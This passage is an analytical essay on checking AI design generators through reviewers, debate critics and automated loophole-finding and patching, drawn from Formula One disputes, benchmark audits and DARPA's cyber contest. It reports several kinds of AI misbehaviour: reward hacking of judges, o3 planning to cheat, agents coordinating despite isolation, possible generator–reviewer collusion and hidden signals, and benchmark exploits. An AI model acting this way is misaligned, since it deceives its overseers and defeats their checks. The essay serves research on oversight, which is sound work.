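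Racing Point's brake ducts satisfied every technical regulation, so better measurement of the parts alone would have found nothing wrong. The breach was in how the team had arrived at their shape. FIA inspectors visited the factory in March, when Racing Point told them about the Mercedes data, but they were there to look at the car as a whole and raised no objection. A rival with something to gain then protested, and the stewards ruled against the team 26 days later. This is only one successful case, so it does not show how many breaches rivals miss. Conformance rules for AI design generators may also concern how a design was produced, for instance by forbidding the generator to copy a competitor's part. Nobody can enforce such a rule without access to the generator's records.

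### Why rivals stay silent

Renault did not protest against the rest of the car, although Racing Point had tried to copy almost all of the Mercedes. The stewards considered copying from photographs standard practice, though "taken to extreme" in this case, and thought no other team could reasonably object. The FIA's engineers said the FIA had tolerated such copying because the copies are never exact and every team can make them.

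A simple model of a rival's decision helps to explain this. Suppose that a rival would gain $\ell$ if officials stopped a practice, but would lose $h$ because it uses the same practice itself. If a protest costs $k$ in money, time and goodwill, and succeeds with probability $q$, the rival protests when

$$q(\ell - h) > k.$$

With $\ell=10$, $q=0.5$ and $k=2$, a rival that does not use the practice expects to gain 5 and protests. A rival for which the practice is worth 8 expects to gain only 1 and does not protest. When all teams benefit equally, $\ell$ equals $h$ and nobody protests.

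Harm to outsiders does not appear in the formula. If every team switched to a brake material that gave off toxic dust, spectators would breathe it, but no team would lose a place. Competition would therefore give no team a reason to object, though a team might still do so out of decency or fear of bad publicity.

Rivals also choose remedies that suit them. In the compression-ratio dispute, Audi, Ferrari and Honda sent the FIA a joint letter, and Autosport noted that some competitors preferred the hot-only test, which suited their own engines. Rivals also decide when to drop a complaint. Renault announced an appeal against the brake-duct ruling, then withdrew it, saying the controversy should be "put behind us". Williams and McLaren backed away from appeals of their own, according to *‘The controversy should be put behind us’* on Formula One's website. Their reasons may have been good, but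 a safety inspector should not be free to drop a case because it has become inconvenient.

### What a substitute would need

Renault's protest worked because four conditions held. Its engineers knew enough to recognise that photographs could not explain the copied surfaces. The stewards could get access to the parts and the computer models. Renault was independent of both teams involved. It also stood to gain from a true objection, and the protest fee gave it a reason to avoid making a false one.

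A firm's own engineers have access to the design and can judge conventional tanks. They may be much less able to judge strange ones, as the radio filter that needed a field scanner suggests. They are also not very independent, because an engineer who objects delays a sale that his employer wants. An outside engineer would have a better incentive if the firm paid him for each confirmed fault.

Competing firms are the closest equivalent to racing teams. A rival tank maker knows the trade, wants the other firm's customers and can saw a tank in half to inspect it. However, it usually gets the tank only after the public does, and it may exaggerate faults to hurt a competitor. If both firms license the same generator, both may be selling tanks with thin walls. A firm that exposes its rival then also exposes itself, so $h$ is large and both stay silent.

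The reward needs some care with any reviewer. Suppose a firm pays $b$ for each fault that a test confirms and charges $f$ for each false alarm. A reviewer who cares only about the money will object when the probability of a fault is above

$$\frac{f}{b+f}.$$

With a reward of 1,000 for a correct objection and a charge of 100 for a wrong one, the reviewer objects to any design with more than about a 9 per cent chance of being faulty. Both payments are needed, because without the charge the reviewer could object to everything without risking any money, and without the reward it would be safest to stay silent. The scheme also needs somebody who can establish whether an objection is correct. Sawing open a tank will settle whether it contains filler, but a dispute about whether a design defeats a rule's purpose may need an argument like the stewards' over the word "design".

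### The case for machine reviewers

Another AI model could review the designs. It would probably cost much less than a rival's engineering department, and a firm could run a thousand reviews of one tank overnight. The model could examine every design before sale instead of a few afterwards. It would have no championship position or tricks to protect, so a firm could ask it about harm to bystanders, which a racing team has little reason to raise.

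A model may also disclose more than a rival would. o3 admitted to METR that it had planned to cheat, which is more than one could expect from a racing team. But o3 misjudged some of its other exploits, so a model that answers willingly may still be wrong.

A reviewer can lack the competence to check a stronger generator's work. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested models on checking one another's solutions to hard mathematics problems. Claude Sonnet 4, a relatively weak checker, could not identify the errors in stronger models' answers. All three models the study compared in detail spotted the weaker model's errors more easily. A firm that buys a powerful generator and a cheap reviewer may therefore do better to make the reviewer the stronger model.

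The most serious objection is that the reviewers may not be independent. Developers train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods, so a reviewer from another company may miss the same faults as the generator. Even a large number of reviews would help little if they all missed the same fault.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Language models often make the same mistakes as each other, at least on questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined cases where two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. On one public leaderboard, covering 71 models and 14,042 questions, the two chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42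 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent at random.

Models from the same company more often gave the same wrong answer when both erred. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. The models in the study are now old, but this pattern gives no reason to expect better ones to err more independently. Kim and colleagues also showed that a model that marks other models' answers against its own will accept a wrong answer whenever it has made the same mistake.

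Results are similar in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

To see what such numbers could mean for inspection, suppose that each of two reviewers misses a fault with probability $m$ and that their misses have correlation $\rho$. The chance that both miss it is

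$$m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m).$$

If each misses one fault in five, a second reviewer helps as follows.

| Correlation between misses | Faults that both reviewers miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% |
| 0.2 (within the human range) | 7% |
| 0.77 (the three models) | 16% |
| 1 (identical) | 20% |

The second model would barely improve on the first. This is only an illustration, because forecasting errors differ from missed faults in tanks, and the correlation could be higher or lower in engineering.

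A different model is still a better checker than the generator itself. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models checked answers to questions about medical images. Each accepted its own errors more readily than other models' errors, even after adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. It measured the gain from checking as the accuracy of the answers a checker accepted minus the accuracy of all the answers. If a model is right 60 per cent of the time and 75 per cent of its accepted answers are right, the gain is 15 points. Gains were largest when the checker came from another model family and smallest when a model checked itself. They shrank as the two models' answers became more alike. Stronger models were worse at checking themselves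 but better at checking models from other families. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' result, since two models can share many errors and still share fewer than a model shares with itself.

Evidence on finding faults in longer pieces of work is weaker. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that a Claude model had written. Two reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7 per cent of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7 per cent. But that was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come because GPT-5.4 is a stronger reviewer, not because it is a different model. Song works alone and could not verify some of the records for the same-model reviews.

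How a firm combines the reviews may matter as much as which models it uses. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. Yet at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of questions.

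That last figure slightly overstates the models' ability, since some of the right answers will have been lucky guesses. But racing's system is already closer to acting on any single objection than to taking a vote. One team's protest was enough to get the brake ducts impounded, and the other teams' silence did not count against it. A firm could likewise investigate any tank that even one reviewer objects to. This would produce more false alarms. If each of 15 reviewers independently and wrongly objected to 5 per cent of sound designs, 54 per cent of those designs would draw at least one objection. The approach is therefore practical only if checking an objection takes little time and money.

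A firm can also make reviewers more independent by giving them different evidence. Two models with the same training will probably disagree more usefully if one of them can run a simulator from another supplier or has the results of a burst test.

### Critics that help a weaker judge

Someone still has to decide whether an objection is right, and that judge may understand the design less well than the generator or the reviewer does. Researchers often study this problem using debate, in which AI models argue opposing sides in front of a person or a weaker model. The model that argues against the design has roughly Renault's role, and the judge has roughly the stewards' role.

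Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a simple version of inspection by rivals on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the debate condition, a critic could also agree or disagree with the answer. The judge's score, out of 100, gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Adding the critic raised that score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and had no measurable benefit in the other two.

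In the three successful pairings, judges improved mainly by approving fewer wrong answers, the error that matters most for tanks. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Neither was true in the other two pairings. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a firm could measure both conditions before relying on a critic. The firm may not need a long debate, since a single critique produced most of the benefit and rebuttals added nothing measurable.

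Debate also seems to help human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. People chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after the debate, and from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent when several people's judgments were combined in a weighted vote. Accuracy did not improve when a single model argued for one answer.

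These gains are large, but guessing would score 50 per cent, and 57.6 per cent accuracy is too low for approving pressure vessels. The study deliberately used unfamiliar topics and had about half the judges start with a false general belief, so engineers reviewing tanks would presumably do better. Results for model judges were mixed. Without an assigned prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0, a drop that could be due to chance. Adding more model judges did not significantly help.

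The critics in those two studies were not trained to win. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained theirs in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which is closer to the situation of a generator that learns from its checker's verdicts. A Gemini model solved mathematics problems, and a weaker Gemini model voted eight times on whether each answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, a critic argued against the answer and received the remaining share as its reward.

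Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell from a peak of 72.6 per cent. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and largely held there. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training without a critic and training on the answers. The solver and the critic were the same model with different instructions. Opposed rewards can therefore make a reviewer useful even when it shares all of the generator's training, though presumably not against errors the model cannot recognise in either role.

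The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments, it won almost every time by writing longer and longer critiques, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, although this can also cut short a good explanation. They think such training will probably produce a critic that exploits the judge by default. The training rewarded the critic for persuading the judge, whether or not its objections were true. In engineering, a firm could instead pay for objections that a physical test confirms, at least for faults that a test can reveal. None of these experiments used physical designs, and a tank's safety is harder to establish than the answer to a mathematics problem.

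### Collusion between generator and reviewer

A reviewer might also recognise a fault and let it pass. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents coordinated during an incident in July 2026, although they were meant to be isolated from one another. A firm should therefore not treat its generator and reviewer as independent merely because they run as separate programs.

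The OpenAI agents' behaviour is much weaker evidence that a generator and its reviewer would collude. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reported that OpenAI had set the agents to work on the same cyber test, so they had similar goals and could help one another. A reviewer rewarded for finding faults in the generator's designs has a reason to expose them. A generator that outputs only a tank's dimensions also has far less opportunity to send messages, though it could in principle hide a signal in the last digits.

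The greater danger may come from the firm's own incentives. If it retrains both models according to how many designs it ships, both score better when the reviewer approves, and they can drift into leniency without communicating. In the brake-duct case, a human parallel, Mercedes was better placed than anyone to recognise its own ducts on another car, but it had supplied the data and did not protest.

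A firm can reduce this risk by keeping sales figures out of the reviewer's training and by sending it only the design file, without the generator's arguments for the design. It can also plant some tanks with known faults, such as filler behind the steel, and count how many the reviewer reports. If the reviewer passes them, the firm should replace it, whether it was colluding or missed the faults. But planted faults only test for tricks people already know, so the firm would still have to saw open some of the tanks the reviewer approved.

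## Experiments with automated exploit-finding and repair

When a tank that the reviewer approved turns out to have thin walls once sawn open, the firm has to patch the rule or the checker so that the next such tank fails. The generator then searches under the patched rule and may find another loophole, which needs another patch.

A firm keeps pace with its generator if it closes loopholes before they do unacceptable harm. Closing them eventually is not enough, because if that takes ten years, tanks that burst in the meantime can injure people standing nearby.

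### How patches multiply

Suppose that each patch opens $b$ new loopholes on average, and that the firm patches each of those in turn. If $b$ is below 1, one original loophole leads to an expected total of

$$1 + b + b^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-b}.$$

The expected total is 2 when $b$ is 0.5 and 10 when $b$ is 0.9. When $b$ is 1 or more, the expected total is unbounded, although a particular chain may still end by chance.

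A patch can create a new gap, as the FIA may do if it tests compression ratios only in hot engines. A patch can also make an old gap worth using. A tank with thin walls contains so little steel that switching to a cheaper, more brittle grade isn't worth the extra welding trouble. Once the firm requires walls to be 4 millimetres thick everywhere, the cheaper steel saves enough money to raise the score, and the generator switches to it. Incomplete patches also count towards $b$, because leaving the original loophole open has the same effect as closing it and opening another.

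The harm also depends on how long loopholes stay open. Suppose the firm sells 200 tanks a week, every tank sold while a loophole is open is faulty, and the loopholes appear one after another.

| New loopholes per patch, $b$ | Expected loopholes | Faulty tanks sold, 3 weeks per patch | Faulty tanks sold, 1 week per patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 600 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1,200 | 400 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6,000 | 2,000 |

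If the firm can accept at most 1,000 faulty tanks, weekly patches keep it within that limit at $b=0.5$ but not at $b=0.9$. Patching three times as fast divides the harm by three, while lowering $b$ from 0.9 to 0.5 divides it by five. A firm that writes hasty patches could therefore lose more from a higher $b$ than it gains from the speed.

Racing officials can patch loopholes slowly. The FIA could let seven races pass before its new compression test began because the worst likely outcome was an unfair result. Officials also see every car again at the next race, so a new rule soon applies to the whole grid. A new rule for tanks, however, affects only those the firm has not yet sold. The others are already in people's garages, and some owners will ignore a recall.

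The obvious precaution is to hold the contest before selling anything, with one program looking for loopholes and another writing patches. Delays then use up only computing and staff time. Researchers have tried this on simulated regulations, tests of AI agents and software. The experiments below give some idea of how such a contest goes, though none of them used physical designs.

### SocioHack's 72 rule systems

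Of these experiments, the SocioHack ones in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* most closely resemble a generator working under written rules. They use 72 simulated rule systems. The researchers built 32 of these from real regulations whose loopholes people had found and authorities had later closed, including rules on drug patents, insider trading, airline tickets and the salary cap in American basketball. They removed the historical patches from these 32 systems and kept them as an answer key.

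Another 20 systems are synthetic. A language model wrote them around planted loopholes of known types, and people checked the results. The last 20 are the same systems rewritten as regulations of invented worlds.

In each round, a fairly small open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads the rules, the scoring scheme and all patches so far, and writes plans for getting a high score, without being asked to find loopholes. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, translates each plan into actions from a hidden list, works out their consequences from fixed rules, and computes the score. A plan that violates a patch earns nothing. A valid plan earns more for beating the best score so far and for ranking well against other plans from the same round.

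The researchers then use these rewards to train the model through reinforcement learning. Each successful loophole also leads to a written patch, which the model receives in the next round.

The main measure is recall, the share of known patches that would have blocked at least one strategy the model found. The researchers compared reinforcement learning with three methods that leave the model unchanged, and gave all four the same number of attempts. Plain sampling makes all the attempts at once, without any patches. Repeated prompting shows the model the growing list of patches. Evolving prompts combines and varies earlier attempts.

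| Method | Real rules | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolving prompts | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

On the real rules, reinforcement learning recovered the most patches and had the best precision, with about 91 per cent of the strategies it found matching a historical patch. Four other open models, trained the same way, recovered between 46 and 52 per cent of the patches, so the result does not depend on one model.

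After the researchers removed near-duplicates, 12.8 per cent of the trained model's strategies for the real rules matched no known patch. Some of these may be loopholes that no regulator has noticed. Others may not work, because the figure includes anything the judging model could not match. Two of the other methods reached 10.9 and 11.3 per cent, so training added little here.

### Penalties, patches and self-criticism

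To test whether heavier penalties would discourage loopholes, the researchers also multiplied all penalties by factors from 0 to 20. In the social media system, for example, a plan normally loses 10 points if the platform removes its content and 100 if the platform suspends the account. Larger penalties delayed the first loophole but hardly changed recall. Even at 20 times the normal level, the model recovered most of the historical patches.

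The likely reason is that plans that stay within the rules seldom trigger the penalties. Changes to the training itself worked slightly better. On three of the real rule systems, recall averaged 70 per cent with ordinary training and 57 per cent with the most effective restraint, which worked by making the model's plans less varied. A design firm that made its model's designs less varied would also lose some good ones.

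For five of the real systems, the researchers extended training from 10 rounds to 100.

| Rule system | Loopholes found | Patches added | Historical patches recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government procurement | 46 | 42 | 80% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 70% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 30% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 70% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 80% |

Most systems reached their highest scores early, but the model kept finding loopholes until the end. Its later plans often scored lower and reused the same trick, reworded to comply with the patches. The researchers explain that many patches prohibited the visible form of an exploit but not the mechanism behind it. A tank rule would have the same weakness if the firm responded to each thin wall by adding a seventh gauge point, then an eighth.

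These counts are not enough to calculate $b$, because nobody knows how many loopholes each system had at the start. If the total of 65 for the airline rules is complete, $b$ is about 0.85 if the rules began with 10 loopholes and about 0.54 if they began with 30. The total may be too low, because the search stopped after 100 rounds, or too high, because a language model may count two versions of one trick as separate loopholes.

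In four of the five systems, none of the model's plans passed in the last round. The patches may have closed every loophole the model could find, or they may have accumulated until even a legitimate plan would have failed. Rules that strict would not solve a tank firm's problem, because the firm still needs some designs to pass.

The models did not reliably flag or refuse exploits. When the researchers asked the trained model to review the loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37 per cent as exploitative. It caught those that mentioned law or ethics more reliably than those that relied on procedural ambiguity. Models often refused when asked directly for loopholes, but almost never when asked to maximise a score. A firm asks its generator for a good tank, not a loophole, so it can't rely on refusals to protect it.

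### Memory or discovery

The historical loopholes are well documented, so the model's training data probably included many of them. Its plan for airline tickets uses a familiar one, hidden-city ticketing, in which the traveller buys a cheaper ticket to a more distant city and gets off at the connection. The plan also includes carrying only hand luggage and booking in a private browser window, which is standard advice on travel forums.

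The judging model matched this one plan to nine of the ten historical amendments. A broad plan built from common knowledge can therefore produce high recall with little searching. Across the 32 real systems, the first strategy that reinforcement learning found in each gave a recall of 44 per cent, and all later strategies together added only 17 percentage points.

The researchers also report that the drug-patent loopholes appeared in roughly the order American institutions dealt with them. The earliest patches correspond to a 2003 law and a 2013 Supreme Court ruling, and later ones to reforms that Congress has considered but not passed. This is one system out of 32. People have written about the older reforms for longer and have debated the pending ones in public, so a model could easily produce the same order from memory.

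The invented worlds are better evidence of discovery, because the model cannot have read their regulations. Recall there was still above 50 per cent, although the planted loopholes followed familiar types that a model might recognise. A model trained only on the real rules had recall on the invented ones more than 15 points higher than a model trained on the invented rules directly. Remembering real rules such as American patent law would hardly help with invented ones, so the model seems to have learned something general about finding gaps. But the comparison uses the best of several saved versions of the model, which probably exaggerates the gain.

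It is less clear whether training is needed at all. On the fictional systems, sampling outperformed reinforcement learning by more than 8 points. The researchers suggest that this is because each system has a single planted weakness, so further rounds add little once the model has found it. But the synthetic systems contain the same weaknesses, and reinforcement learning did better on those by almost 8 points. Recall from sampling rose from 44 to 61 per cent when only the story changed. With 20 systems in each set, much of these differences could be due to chance.

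Sampling without training recovered more than half of the historical patches. A firm that never trains its generator on the checker's verdicts could therefore still end up with loopholes by generating many designs and keeping those that score best.

The other weakness of the experiments is that language models run the simulation and judge the results. When the researchers checked both steps against people, the judging model agreed with human decisions on 93 of 100 pairs of strategies and patches, and people accepted about 90 per cent of the actions that the simulator inferred from the plans. These are good figures, but they measure how well the models read texts. They do not show that the traveller's plan would have worked with a real airline, and the researchers present the results as evidence for a mechanism, not as a measure of real damage.

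*LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) reports a similar result in simulated lawsuits, where learning agents found sequences of legally valid moves that raised the other side's costs.

### Checking the outcome

If patches fail because they address the form of an exploit, a regulator could check for the harm itself. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) explores this with 80 simulated firms that learn from their profits how close to a legal limit to operate. He chose the costs, profits and harms of each strategy, so the results follow from those assumptions and are not estimates for any real industry.

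Making the rules machine-readable raised the share of firms just inside the limit from 36.7 to 41.1 per cent, and raised an index of consumer harm from 0.175 to 0.202. Some of this increase comes from the assumption that clear rules also let firms copy each other's profitable tricks faster. When the regulator regularly updated the limit, harm fell only to 0.194. Combining updates with outcome checks and partly random audits reduced it to 0.177 without increasing the expected number of audits.

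Most of the reduction in harm came from the outcome checks. Removing them raised harm back up to 0.197, while removing only the random element raised it to 0.179. But 80 per cent of the firms' choices were still strategies near the edge of the rules, compared with 87 per cent before, and the checks work only if the regulator can observe harm, even if only roughly and with some delay. For tanks, an outcome check could mean pumping up a sample of them until they burst. This would catch thin walls and brittle steel without the rule-writer having to think of either, but it would miss a tank that rusts through after six years.

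### Tests that accept work nobody did

Stronger evidence about repeated patching comes from checkers in real use. Companies compare AI agents using agent benchmarks, which are sets of automatically scored tasks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, April 2026) describes an audit of eight of them by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. Their exploit program scored about 100 per cent on six benchmarks, about 98 per cent on a seventh and 73 per cent on the last, without solving any of the tasks.

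The team then automated the audit with BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to read a benchmark's program, list its flaws and build an exploit (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*). To make the test fair, the exploit has to run through the benchmark's official procedure and use only information and actions available to an ordinary agent. BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them.

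Wang and colleagues sort the flaws into eight types, most of which have an equivalent in a hypothetical checker for tanks.

| Weakness in the benchmark | Equivalent in a tank checker |
|---|---|
| The agent and the scoring program share a workspace | The generator can alter the checker's files |
| The agent can reach the answers | The generator can read the positions of the gauge points |
| The scoring program runs submitted material as code | A design file can contain a program that the checker runs |
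| A judging model follows instructions in the answer | A note in the design persuades the reviewing model to approve it |
| The scoring program matches text too loosely | The checker accepts any material with "steel" in its name |
| The scoring logic has gaps | A tank passes when its simulation crashes |
| The scoring program trusts results that the agent can influence | The generator supplies its own stress calculation |
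| The agent has permissions that it doesn't need | The generator can reach the firm's other computers |

A generator that outputs only a tank's dimensions could not use most of these, because it has no access to files or programs. It could still exploit gaps in the logic. A shape so odd that it crashes the simulation would pass every time, and a search that kept high-scoring designs would soon produce more shapes like it.

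Most of the flaws affected either a single task or a whole benchmark. The number of flaws is therefore a poor measure of the danger, because one flaw that makes every task in a benchmark exploitable matters more than dozens that each affect a single task.

The repair experiment used the coding agent Claude Code both to attack the benchmarks, as part of BenchJack, and to write the patches. After one round of patches, almost none of the original exploits worked. But when BenchJack ran a fresh attack on the patched benchmarks, it often succeeded, which a test against only the known exploits would have missed. The patches cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four of the ten benchmarks.

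Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the benchmarks' original design. The patches that held were on well-designed benchmarks, such as those that properly separated the scoring program from the agent. Where the scoring program and the agent ran in the same process, the defender could block one route after another without fixing the flaw that created them. In the patch model, $b$ stayed near 1 or above until somebody rebuilt the benchmark.

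The team continued for three rounds on the four better-designed benchmarks. The share of exploitable tasks fell with every round, from near 100 per cent to below 10 per cent on all four. It fell to zero on WebArena, which tests agents on websites, and OSWorld, which tests them on desktop computers. This is the clearest evidence here that repeated patching can converge, though the team had chosen these four benchmarks because the first patches had worked on them.

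A count of zero exploits also means only that BenchJack found no more. Claude Code may have missed the same weaknesses as both attacker and defender, so a firm could use an attacking agent from another developer. The firm should also run some designs known to be good through the patched checker, because a checker that rejects every design would also show zero exploits.

BenchJack was built to cheat, so its scores show that the loopholes existed, not that an ordinary agent would have used them.

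### A contest in repairing software

Automated repair has done best with ordinary software flaws. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA, seven finalist teams built systems that had to find and patch flaws in real open-source programs without human help. The organisers planted 63 flaws for the final. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of them (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent). In the semifinal a year earlier, 37 per cent were found and 25 per cent patched.

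The teams submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, and each completed task cost about $152. Their systems also discovered 18 flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that they produced patches for 11 of the 12 flaws in Java programs and none of the six in C programs. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the finalists found 83 more vulnerabilities in over 30 projects during a follow-up that ended in March 2026.

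Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the final in detail in *SoK*. A system typically proved a flaw by supplying an input that made the program fail. Most teams' systems then tested a patch by checking that the program still built, that the input no longer made it fail, and that the project's own tests still passed. The organisers also ran each patch against the failing inputs other teams had found, so a patch that blocked only its own team's input could fail.

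Automatic checks still let many bad patches through. Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler repair agents the planted flaws, along with an input that triggered each one, and had two people review the results. For Claude Code, 20 of 53 patches (37.7 per cent) passed every automatic check but were wrong. For an agent specialised in security patches, 26 of 57 (45.6 per cent) did the same.

Some of these patches stopped the crash without removing its cause, for instance by limiting how often a faulty loop could repeat. Others changed what the program did, making an image library draw the wrong colours along the edges. One introduced a memory leak. A patch that passes the tests but leaves the flaw in place gets through a loophole in the rules for accepting patches.

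If every wrong patch left or created exactly one problem, and someone always noticed it, $b$ would be about 0.38 for Claude Code and 0.46 for the specialised agent. Each original flaw would then need 1.6 or 1.8 patches on average, which is quite manageable at 45 minutes each. Both agents used a model from February 2025, and current models may well do better. But the reviewers needed two weeks of work to find the bad patches, and a firm that skipped the review would not have noticed them.

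The finalists' own patches varied even more, from 23.3 to 100 per cent correct, with the winner at 83.8 per cent. The team with the perfect record filtered its patches strictly and ran each patched program on generated inputs for five minutes. Zhang and colleagues think it may also have been lucky in which flaws it patched.

### What a tank lacks

Software has several advantages over physical designs for automated repair. An input that crashes a program will usually crash every copy of it, and repeating the crash takes almost no time or money. Testing a tank until it bursts destroys it, and the next tank may burst at a different pressure because its weld is slightly better.

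Software tools can also automatically detect many kinds of failure, such as a program writing outside its allotted memory, even if nobody suspected that particular flaw. No instrument detects physical hazards in general. A burst test, for example, will not reveal that a tank's coating gives off poisonous vapour. Even in software, repair went badly without a clear signal. In seven Java cases, neither the finalists nor the two simpler agents produced a valid patch. Four of those cases involved endless loops, which give little indication of where the fault lies.

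It also takes little time to check that a software patch has not broken something else. The programs in the contest took between 16 seconds and about 8 minutes to build, and most came with tests that people had written over the years. An engineer who changes the shape of a tank may need months of filling and emptying it to learn whether the new seam will crack. A simulation is quicker but tests only a model of the tank, while software tests run on the program that people will use.

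The contest was also easier than searching a new rulebook for loopholes because teams could prepare for familiar kinds of flaws. The organisers modelled most of the planted flaws on past ones, and basic techniques were enough to find or patch about half of them. A rule-writer cannot prepare in the same way for what a generator will do with a rule that nobody has used before.

Finally, the owner of a program can install a patch over a network, though this can take months. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* quotes an official's estimate that health care takes an average of 491 days to patch a vulnerability, and other sectors take 60 to 90. If writing the patch used to take a programmer a week, writing it in 45 minutes shortens a 60-day delay by about 12 per cent. With tanks, almost all the delay would come from finding the owners and persuading them to send the tanks back.

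The checker is software, however, so a firm can repair it. If it has been approving tanks whose simulations crashed, an engineer can probably fix that in an afternoon. The firm can then run the corrected checker on the stored design of every tank it has sold, and at least identify which owners to call.
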